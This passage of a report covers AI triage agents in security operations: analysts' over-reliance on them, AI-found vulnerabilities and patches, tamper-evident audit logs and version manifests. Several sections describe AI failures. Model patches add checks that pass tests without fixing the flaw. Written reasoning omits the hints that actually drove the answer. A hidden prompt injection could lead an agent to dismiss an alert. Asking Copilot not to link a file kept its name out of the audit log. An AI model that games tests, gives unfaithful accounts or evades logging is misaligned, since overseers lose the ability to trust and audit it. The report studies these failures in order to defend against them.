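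The results were better when analysts edited the AI's draft. Two other analysts preferred the edited version in 77% of comparisons and the original human summary in 11%. The editors reported correcting factual errors in 44% of the drafts, close to the 42% error rate in the earlier comparisons. That suggests they noticed many of the errors, but nobody counted how many remained.

Analysts took 250 seconds on average to edit an AI draft and 310 to write from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. They had to check every fact in the drafts, and one said that editing took longer than starting afresh when the AI made things up. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, dates from 2024 and is far behind current ones, so its error rates are out of date. Drafts from better models still need the same checking, because a reviewer who doesn't know where the errors are has to check a good draft as thoroughly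 as a bad one.

### How checking lapses

Reviewers may also get out of the habit of checking a tool that is usually right. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One SOC manager said that people see the tool working well, and then one day "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" In the manager's account, they skip it again, and eventually the model is making decisions that nobody noticed they had handed over to it.

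The practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks the interviewers asked about. They blamed it on time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and explanations that sound coherent even when they are wrong. They also thought that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. A few admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is a problem if, as others thought, junior staff gain the most from using one.

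These are opinions, many of them based on prediction rather than experience, but one small experiment is consistent with them. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts judged phishing emails and network intrusions with help from a language model. The model's definite tone affected how much they trusted it and whether they changed their answers, and they relied on it more on complex tasks.

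### What review costs the example firm

The example firm's agent escalates 313 alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 26 analyst-hours a day, or more than three full eight-hour shifts. Five minutes may be too low, since the three main users of the Companion took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, although those times include interruptions. At 7.6 minutes, the firm would need 40 analyst-hours a day. Bono's analysts took about two minutes per email (the paper labels its times as seconds, but they are consistent only if read as minutes), but they were judging single emails for a speed bonus.

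If the firm paid for only 16 analyst-hours, each escalation would get three minutes. The queue would still look fully reviewed.

The agent escalates 96% of real attacks. If reviewers wrongly close 10% of the real attacks they see, the firm's combined detection rate is

0.96 × (1 − 0.10) = 86%

The 10% is an assumption, but it is plausible because Bono's analysts cleared 12% of the attacks that the agent had correctly flagged. The firm's reviewers have a harder job in one respect, because they spend most of the day dismissing false alarms. Only one in 22 of the firm's escalations is a real attack, whereas four out of five flagged emails in the trial were malicious.

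Of 15 real attacks a day, the agent misses 0.6 and the reviewers mistakenly close another 1.4. Halving the reviewers' errors would therefore catch more than twice as many additional attacks as halving the agent's. Buyers who compare products by detection rate alone overlook the reviewers' errors, which account for most of the missed attacks.

### Remedies

Linking each claim to its source is the easiest improvement, and it works better than having the tool explain its answers. *Trusting the Tool* cites some studies in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and others in which explanations reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Bono's analysts had an explanation for every false verdict, and almost half still missed the attack. The Companion's screenshots are a better model because an analyst can check them at a glance. They show only what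 the tool examined, so a report should also list the sources the tool couldn't reach.

Another remedy is to have the analyst record a judgement before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among "cognitive forcing" methods, which reduce over-reliance in experiments. An analyst who investigates every alert from scratch saves no time, but a SOC could avoid much of that work by showing the evidence the agent has gathered and hiding its verdict until the analyst has entered one. The South Florida analysts valued the evidence more than the verdicts, and in Bono's trial the verdicts and explanations accounted for only 17% of the productivity gain. The analyst would still know that the agent had escalated the alert, and would still miss anything the agent had failed to collect. None of these studies tested this arrangement in a SOC.

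Managers can also test their reviewers the way Bono did, by mixing known errors into the queue. They might replay a past attack with a report that understates the evidence. Reviewing two such cases a day would take ten minutes and produce about 60 results a month. If reviewers missed six of the 60, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. If they kept missing 10%, the range would narrow to between 7% and 14% after six months. Someone has to keep a list of the planted cases and withdraw each one before an analyst disconnects a real machine. Planted errors have not been proven to make reviewers more careful.

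Adding a second reviewer takes far more work. SOC staff told Thurner and colleagues that they already require two people to approve a new response playbook, but escalations are far more common than new playbooks. Showing the second person only the escalations that the first wants to close would save little, because nearly all escalations are harmless. At the example firm, the second person would still have to review about 300 of the 313.

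| Arrangement at the example firm | Analyst-hours a day | Real attacks caught, of 15 | Combined detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who wrongly closes 10% | 26 | 13.0 | 86% |
| A second reviewer checks closures and catches half of the first's errors | 51 | 13.7 | 91% |
| A second reviewer checks closures and catches 90% of the first's errors | 51 | 14.3 | 95% |

The last row assumes that the two people's errors are independent. That is unlikely if both read the same AI report, and a second opinion adds little if it comes from the same source as the first. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to 21 master's students, 11 working unaided and 10 with a language model. The students with a model did better on routine tasks such as recognising phishing, but their answers were more alike. When matching four defences to four threats, everyone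 with a model agreed on two of the defences, while the unaided students were divided on all four. The groups were tiny, however.

The second reviewer should therefore see neither the agent's verdict nor the first reviewer's. Even then, doubling the workload to catch perhaps one more attack a day is hard to justify for every laptop alert. A second review makes more sense for escalations that involve payment servers or administrators' accounts, where one wrongly closed attack could cost more than a year of the extra reviewing.

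## Checking vulnerabilities and patches that AI reports

A reported software flaw is easier to check than an alert. Anyone with a copy of the program can give it the input that supposedly triggers the flaw, see whether it does something it shouldn't, and repeat the test. An alert concerns an event that happened once, so a second analyst can only form another opinion of the same evidence. The right verdict often depends on who was behind the event and why. For example, a student's tunnel at South Florida looked much like an attacker's.

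Experiments work best on memory-corruption flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't access. Developers can build a test copy with a sanitizer, which checks each memory access and stops the program at the first illegal one. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concentrated on these flaws in an early search because they were the easiest to confirm objectively. Mistakes in a program's rules are harder to test for. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, the program doesn't crash, so the tester has to know who was supposed to see them.

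### One report from discovery to release

A report usually needs seven steps before users are safe from the flaw.

| Step | Who does it now | What success leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault in an isolated copy | Mostly machines | That an attacker could exploit it |
| Remove duplicates | Machines, then people | That nobody else has reported it |
| Confirm that an attacker could reach it | Machines suggest a route, people judge it | That real installations are exposed |
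| Rate severity | Machines suggest a rating, people decide | The harm to any particular user |
| Disclose it to the maintainer | Machines can send it, people set the pace | That anyone will fix it |
| Test the patch | Mostly machines | That the cause is gone and nothing else broke |
| Accept the patch | People | That users will install it |

A recent flaw in curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet with billions of installations, went through most of these steps. On 15 September 2026, curl's security team received a report from Luna Tong of Anthropic, who had used OSS Scanner, the company's service for scanning open-source software. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in a post in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives* that curl released a block of memory but kept a pointer to it, a mistake known as a use-after-free. A malicious server could interrupt an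 upload, get its own data into that block and make curl run the attacker's code.

The report came with a Docker image, a packaged copy of the vulnerable setup that runs separately from the rest of the computer. The team confirmed the flaw within hours. Building a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that it now takes "just a prompt or two".

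Duplicates arise because one mistake can crash a program in several places. Software can group similar crashes, but it misses many duplicates. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. As of 2 November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries (23%) were duplicates of Anthropic's other findings. Anthropic acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of these duplicates had already gone to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. A reviewer also has to check that each flaw still exists. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

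Reproducing a crash doesn't show that an attacker could exploit it. To exploit the curl flaw, an attacker needed a victim who was uploading about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The attacker also had to know the victim's type of processor and predict a memory layout that differs between versions of Linux. An attempt would most likely have caused a crash. Many AI-written reports describe far less plausible attacks, with combinations of curl options that no real application would use.

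Because of those obstacles, curl's team rated the flaw "high" instead of "critical". Even so, it was only the third high-severity flaw the project had published since 2021. Models overrate severity. Garrity reports that among the ledger findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Severity depends partly on how people use a program, which isn't evident from its code.

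curl kept the details private until it released the fix on 14 October, having shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six. Users still had to install it. SRLabs, a security research company, argues that a finding reduces risk only once the projects and products that depend on the code have adopted the fix.

### Patches that pass their tests

The basic check of a patch is that the reproducer no longer triggers the vulnerability and the program's existing tests still pass, but a bad patch can meet both conditions.

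Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space that holds 64 characters, and the reproducer crashes it with a name of 100. A patch that rejects names of 100 characters or more stops this crash, but a name of 80 still overflows the space. Another patch might cut every name to 20 characters, which removes the overflow but corrupts customer records. The existing tests will still pass if they only use short names.

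In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six complex, high-impact flaws. They varied the prompts, the accuracy of the information they supplied and whether the model could revise its patch after automatic checks. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches succeeded. Some fixed only part of the flaw, and others added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

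The study by Mierczuk and colleagues is mainly evidence that passing tests is too low a standard for accepting a patch. They also conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix flaws, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from six deliberately difficult cases and two models that their makers have since replaced. Google DeepMind's CodeMender has contributed fixes to open-source software, which shows that AI-written patches can be good enough for real projects.

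curl's recent experience is mixed. On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent the project 45 reports of vulnerabilities, many with suggested patches. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. One report had the problem backwards. It recommended replacing curl's correct behaviour with an inferior method, which would have introduced the very vulnerability the report warned about. A maintainer who accepted that patch out of automation bias would have made curl less secure.

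A better test of a patch includes trying variations on the original attack, looking for the same mistake elsewhere in the code and comparing the old and new versions on ordinary input. Software can do most of this, but someone who knows what the program is for has to decide whether a change in behaviour is acceptable. A staged release limits the damage if that person is wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, which scans an organisation's own code, proposes changes for people to review and doesn't apply them itself.

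### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

In *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2025) surveyed 60 security practitioners in 27 countries about AI tools that find, assess and repair software flaws. About 69% of users were satisfied, and they valued the tools' speed and coverage. They also complained of false positives and missing context, and they had people check the tools' output before acting on it. The study was published in December 2025, but the answers date from that spring, and the respondents were freelancers from one hiring platform.

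curl used to receive reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. Stenberg says these have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that the reports that replaced them are mostly accurate. Like human reporters, the models still have trouble telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

The 45 reports from OSS Scanner show how large that problem is.

| curl's verdict | Reports |
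|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a harmful suggested fix | 1 |

Of the scanner's reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, which is what the scanner was built to find. The second figure would have been somewhat higher a year ago, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

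Anthropic's headline accuracy figure is closer to the first measure. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws the maintainer probably won't fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code (Anthropic, 2026). Many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as correct under that definition. The firms also reviewed only 17% of the candidates, starting with those that looked most serious, so the figure can't be applied to the rest.

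### Anthropic's ledger

The ledger grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software using its Mythos model. Few of the candidate flaws had been patched as of 2 November, according to the company's figures.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
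| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is much harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

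The two counts of fixes are compatible. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the figures, explains that Anthropic knows of 629 patched flaws, of which 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Counting fixes by ledger status therefore understates progress. VulnCheck's most damaging statistic, that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between early September and November, uses that count. Over roughly the same period, the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629.

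A finding marked "duplicate" in the ledger matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the growing number of duplicates is evidence of poor sorting more than of slow reporting. VulnCheck instead blames the increase on delay, saying that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

The criticism of the backlog is sound. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%, according to figures preserved by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. By November the share had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports were only weeks old, and maintainers may yet reject others.

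### Why checking and repair fall behind

Companies can quickly buy the computing needed to find more flaws, but few people know the code well enough to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws as of early October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November there were roughly 9,000 more candidates, but only about 400 more reviews by outside firms. Anthropic and the firms also lack the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws, so some have to wait.

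Reviewing the vulnerabilities an AI reports can cost far more than generating the reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells application-security tools. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with nine cents to generate each one. Half an hour may be optimistic, since a curl report takes hours to days to assess, although the fix is usually quick once the team understands the problem.

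In September 2025 curl received three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. For about a week in October 2026 it received around ten a day, roughly twenty times the earlier rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each report took only two hours, ten would take 20 hours of work a day, and the security team had seven members in 2025.

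To cope, the project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026 and accepted no reports in July. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before a fix is ready.

Anthropic had too few reviewers, so it let projects receive reports that no person had checked. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as a fast track for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This moves the checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The curl project asked to join, and by 18 November it had assessed all 45 reports, but 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings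 stay this trivial. If curl left, it would risk missing bugs like September's use-after-free, which the same scanner found.

Maintainers may fix more of the reported flaws when each finding is checked before it is sent. KIberblick runs a small AI flaw-finding service, KIberschutz, which verifies every finding and attaches evidence before a maintainer sees it. The service has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because a project can handle eight reports far more easily than 45 at once, and KIberblick is describing its own product.

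An organisation that scans its own code has the same problem on a smaller scale, but it controls both the scanner and the repair team. It can limit each scan to as many findings as its engineers can check, starting with those that have a reproducer that works on the current version. It should also judge the tool by the number of fixes that reach users, because a long list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would mainly help an attacker who stole it.

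## What the audit log records and how it is protected

The example firm's triage agent dismisses about four real attacks a week. When one of them is discovered, perhaps months later, an investigator has to reconstruct the decision from the audit log. The investigator needs to know what the agent saw and did, which version was running, what it had permission to do, who approved the decision and what happened next. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that in organisations this information is often scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and email threads.

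### A record of one dismissal

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data, and changing even one character changes the hash. An invented record for one dismissed alert might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | No. 48,213, 17 November 2026, 02:14:09 UTC |
| Alert | A-77120: laptop 212 contacted an unfamiliar internet address |
| Input references | Location and hash of the alert and of the laptop's activity log |
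| Tool calls and raw results | Network log query: 14 rows, kept in full. Reputation lookup: no reports of abuse. Email log query: timed out |
| Verdict and confidence | Harmless, 71% |
| Manifest identifier | triage-1103b |
| Permissions | Read logs; dismiss alerts rated medium or lower |
| Approver | None required, under rule 4 |
| Human edit | None |
| Outcome | Alert closed at 02:14:09 |
| Previous record's hash | 7c1e |

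The manifest identifier points to a file that lists the exact parts of the system version. The log keeps the raw results because a model's summary of them can be wrong. At South Florida, anyone with the raw results could have seen that the Companion had invented a web address. The email query's timeout needs its own entry so that an investigator doesn't mistake a query that got no answer for one that found nothing. The approver field shouldn't be blank either, because a blank could mean that nobody had to approve the dismissal or that the software failed to record who did.

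If an analyst later changes the verdict, the log should keep this record unchanged and add a new one that refers to it. Otherwise an investigator can't see doubts like those the South Florida analysts deleted from the Companion's reports.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI agents in general. The record lists the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, which helps when other software blocks or alters a request. For each approval, it includes who approved the action, when, and the text that person saw. The paper also recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that action.

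Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the proper field returned just that one. The researchers planted the incidents and wrote the queries themselves. They also compared against very plain logging, so a SOC with decent search software would gain less.

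### Why an explanation doesn't prove a cause

Many agents also write out their reasoning. That text is reliable evidence of what the model produced, but not of why it reached its verdict. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint at the answer to a question and, when the hint changed the model's answer, checking whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models' written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reader still can't tell from the text what it leaves out.

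Suppose the agent wrote that it dismissed alert A-77120 because the address belonged to a software-update service. The real cause might have been an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a file name. An investigator could run the same version of the agent on the same inputs several times, with and without the file name, and compare the verdicts. The log preserves the inputs and version needed for this test. The order of the records alone can't establish the cause, and Ojewale and colleagues state that an audit trail shows the sequence of events but not causation.

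Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's raw reasoning out of the log because its form varies between models, it can contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Leaving out everything the model wrote would be too strict for a triage agent's log.

The log should include the explanation the analyst read, whether or not it was accurate, because it may have influenced the analyst's decision. False verdicts appear to have influenced analysts' decisions in Microsoft's trial.

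### Linking the records

An intruder or an employee with something to hide may want to alter the log. A hash chain makes alterations detectable by including in each record the hash of the record before it. The hashes below are invented and shortened. Real hashes made with SHA-256, a common method, have 64 characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | Email log query times out | 02ab | 7c1e |
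| 48,213 | Agent dismisses alert, confidence 71% | 7c1e | b93a |
| 48,214 | Agent opens the next alert | b93a | 4f05 |

Suppose someone changes the confidence in record 48,213 from 71% to 97% to make the dismissal look safer. A checking program recalculates the record's hash and gets d228, which doesn't match the stored hash, b93a. They could replace b93a with d228, but record 48,214 still lists b93a as the previous hash. Changing that entry would change record 48,214's own hash, 4f05, so they would have to update every later record in the log as well.

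*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a chain of this kind with 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and swaps, and the checking program detected all of them. That result follows from the design, but it assumes that whoever alters the log doesn't recalculate the rest of the chain, which takes a computer a few seconds at most. Nakrani acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage could do this and leave a log that passes every check.

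The newest record is even less protected, because no later record contains its hash. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log, a simple hash chain revealed the changes at nine positions but did not reveal those at the end.

### Short proofs and an outside witness

A Merkle tree condenses many records into one hash, called the root. Software combines the records' hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. With the three records above, it would hash 7c1e with b93a to get A, and 4f05 with itself to get B, because there is no fourth record. Hashing A and B together gives the root.

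To prove that the dismissal is in the log, the firm supplies record 48,213 and the hashes 7c1e and B. A verifier hashes the record, combines the result with 7c1e to get A, then combines A with B and compares the result with the root. If the confidence in the record has been altered to 97%, the two won't match. The verifier never sees the other two records, which is useful when they concern other people.

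The proofs stay short as the log grows. A proof for a log of 60,000 records needs 16 hashes, or about half a kilobyte. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took about 3 kilobytes. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree.

None of this helps if the culprit can also replace the root, so an outside party should hold a copy of it. If someone then rewrites the whole log, the new root won't match that copy. The outside copy also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, and in tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the system with an outside root detected the second one.

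They used a public blockchain as the outside party, but they accept that simpler arrangements are sometimes enough. They consider a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same timestamping service can use that service. A blockchain makes sense mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

An outside root protects only the records that went into it. If the firm deposits a root every hour, an intruder who takes over the log can still alter up to an hour of records. The intruder can also add false records from then on, and the chain will preserve them just as it preserves true ones.

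### Storage and delay

Protecting the log adds little time or storage per event. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to 30 milliseconds, because the software was preparing a root for the blockchain. Nakrani measured 22 microseconds per event on a different computer, and 1.21 seconds to check a chain of 100,000 events. Most of these measurements used artificial workloads.

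Checking signatures before each action adds time. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires a signed description of every tool request before the request runs. The paper reports a median checking time of 1.9 milliseconds with the fastest of three models, and an upper limit of 9.4 milliseconds on edge devices (small computers outside the data centre). These figures deserve caution because the paper's table of experimental settings still contains placeholders such as "specify actual value".

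If the example firm's agent creates 20 records per alert, it will write 60,000 a day. At 512 bytes each, these would take up 31 megabytes a day, or about 11 gigabytes a year. Recording them would take roughly 20 seconds of computing a day, mostly to prepare roots. At the blockchain prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, depositing a root after every 100 records would cost about $1.40 a day. Storing the raw results, at 20 kilobytes per record, would add roughly 440 gigabytes a year. That is still a small expense compared with the 26 analyst-hours the firm spends on escalations every day.

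### Events that never reach the log

A chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If an action bypasses the recording software, the remaining records still pass every check.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a gap of this kind. The audit log should name any file that Copilot summarises, but on 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that it sometimes didn't. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could keep a file's name out of the log just by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. A departing employee could have used this to read confidential documents without leaving a record of which ones. Korman came across the gap while testing a product that relied on the log, so other users had probably triggered it by accident.

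Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. It first said this was because customers didn't have to take any action, and later because the flaw wasn't "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, a year before the fix.

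*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test after the fix in which the tester asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record still named the files. Customers' older logs may still have gaps, so an organisation investigating a leak from before 18 August 2025 can't conclude that nobody read a file through Copilot just because the log doesn't name it.

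A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that the product failed to log four kinds of administrative change in late August and September 2025. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off conversation recording, published the changes and then extracted data anonymously. The audit log would have shown none of those changes. Microsoft fixed all four logging failures by October, but in Datadog's November tests two of the four kinds of change were again missing from the log. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

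Deployers therefore need to test logging repeatedly, especially after updates. Any deployer can copy the method used by researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. They performed several actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched for the entries.

A SOC can also check the log against counts from other systems. If the detection system sent the example firm's agent 3,000 alerts yesterday, the log should contain 3,000 verdicts. If the email system deleted 40 messages on the agent's behalf, the log should contain 40 deletions. These comparisons would show that an agent had skipped whole records, but they wouldn't have revealed the file names missing from Copilot's entries.

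### Log access and clocks

The agent shouldn't control its own log. Separate software should write each record as it carries out the agent's request, because a prompt injection could otherwise lead the model to omit or falsify an entry. That software needs a credential that lets it add records but not change or delete them.

People with access to the log need similar limits. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes insiders who abuse logs among the attackers to plan for, and lists separation of duties as a defence. At the example firm, the staff who run the triage agent shouldn't administer its log. The log should also record who reads or exports it, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest.

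Wrong clocks can make an otherwise accurate log show events in the wrong order. In the 128-second response at QNET, for example, a containment server whose clock was three minutes slow would have logged the device as going offline before the first detection. The *Agent Flight Recorder* numbers records in increasing order, so their order doesn't depend on a clock. The numbers show the order in which records reached the log, which may differ from the order in which events happened on separate machines. Each record should therefore include the time on the source machine and the time it reached the log.

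Clock errors can also affect what an agent can do. In Jamshidi and colleagues' system, a signed request expires after a set period, so a wrong clock could make the system reject a valid request or accept an expired one that an attacker has replayed.

### Privacy, secrets and retention

A triage agent's log contains a lot of other people's information, such as emails that employees reported and commands they typed. Microsoft limits this exposure by recording less in its main audit log. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, that log deliberately omits the text of Copilot's prompts and responses, which investigators have to retrieve with a separate legal-discovery tool.

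Encryption lets a deployer keep the text but restrict who reads it. The *Agent Flight Recorder* stores the full content of events separately from the chain and encrypts each event with its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. However, the software derives those keys from a single batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can read everything in the batch.

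To erase an event, the deployer destroys the means of decrypting it. Destroying only the event's own key isn't enough, because the batch key can be used to regenerate it. The hashes stay in place, so the chain still passes its checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this erasure always satisfies privacy law.

Passwords and access keys are a particular danger in a log of full prompts. If a deployer puts a password in the agent's prompt, the log will contain thousands of copies of it. Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that an attacker may recover prompts, and to keep secrets out of them. The software that carries out the agent's requests can add the password after the model has finished writing. A deployer who finds a password in the log should change that password immediately, since backups may hold copies even after it is deleted from the log.

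Hashes don't fully hide information either. Anyone who suspects that a hash stands for a particular employee's email address can hash that address and see whether the two hashes match. Adding a secret random value to the address before hashing it prevents this.

How long to keep the log depends on the law and on how long it usually takes to discover missed attacks. The example firm could afford to store its small records for several years and the bulky raw results for perhaps one. Keeping everything forever creates legal risks as well as privacy risks. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that if records show Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, however briefly Copilot used them.

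### Two designs compared

Two audit log designs published in 2026 differ most in how much text they keep. The January design, by Ojewale and colleagues, covers the whole life of a language model, from its training data to incident handling. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) covers a single tool that helps engineers find hazards in systems such as car brakes and infusion pumps. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design for hazards and derived eight governance rules from the results.

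| | Ojewale and colleagues | Tetteh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What creates a record | Training, deployment, requests, incidents and human decisions | Every call to a model, plus a manifest for each run |
| Human decisions | Approvals, exceptions and formal statements, with a named owner and reasons | A written reason for releasing a report that failed its checks |
| Prompts and responses | Hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs under tighter access | Hashes only, unless the user chooses to keep the full text |
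| Protection of the log | Hash chain, with optional signatures | Entries added to the end of a file, with no previous-record hash among the listed fields |

Ojewale and colleagues have the better model for approvals and protection against tampering. Their log also covers exceptions to normal rules, such as permission to skip a test before an urgent update, along with the time limit and the person responsible. Their software is a demonstration, and they describe the extra work as modest but report no timings.

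The rules by Tetteh and colleagues are more precise about individual model calls. Each log entry includes the step, the model, its settings, the time taken and any error. The group also put the eight rules in the model's prompt, tested it with 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, and found no significant effect on the safety of its answers. This is unsurprising because rules about logging govern the software around the model, so a deployer has to enforce them there, as the group did.

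Storing only hashes by default would be a mistake for a triage agent. One of the eight rules requires enough information to reconstruct what the model received and answered, but a hash can only confirm that a surviving copy is genuine. Engineers analysing a brake design probably still have the design document a year later, whereas a SOC may have overwritten the laptop's activity log within weeks. Someone investigating a missed attack would then have the hash but no log from which to reconstruct what the model received.

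## Tracking versions and releasing changes

The audit log shows that version triage-1103b dismissed alert A-77120. An investigator who knew only the name of the model in that version could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because the same model can behave differently from one month to the next.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming agent from spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the models. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the models spent less time reasoning before they answered. On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every later turn, which left the agent without its earlier reasons for what it was doing. On 16 April, it added a prompt instruction that limited most final answers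 to 100 words, and a broader test later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. They all affected Opus 4.6, so a log that recorded only the model's name and version would not have shown any of them.

### The parts of a manifest

A version manifest records such changes. The one for triage-1103b might look like this, with invented entries.

| Part | Entry |
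|---|---|
| Model | Provider's snapshot dated 15 September 2026 |
| Model settings | Temperature 0, high reasoning effort |
| Prompts | Triage instructions, hash 5e21 |
| Tools | Network log query 3.2, reputation lookup 1.8, email log query 2.0 |
| Permissions | Read logs; dismiss alerts rated medium or lower |
| Reference data | List of the firm's computers, 2 November; 212 saved analyst corrections, hash 90cf |
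| Thresholds | Dismiss at 70% confidence or higher |
| Serving software | Agent software 4.1, hash e7d3; provider's servers unknown |

Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing words. The threshold is the confidence level below which an alert goes to a person. The agent judged alert A-77120 harmless with 71% confidence, so a threshold of 75% would have sent it to a person.

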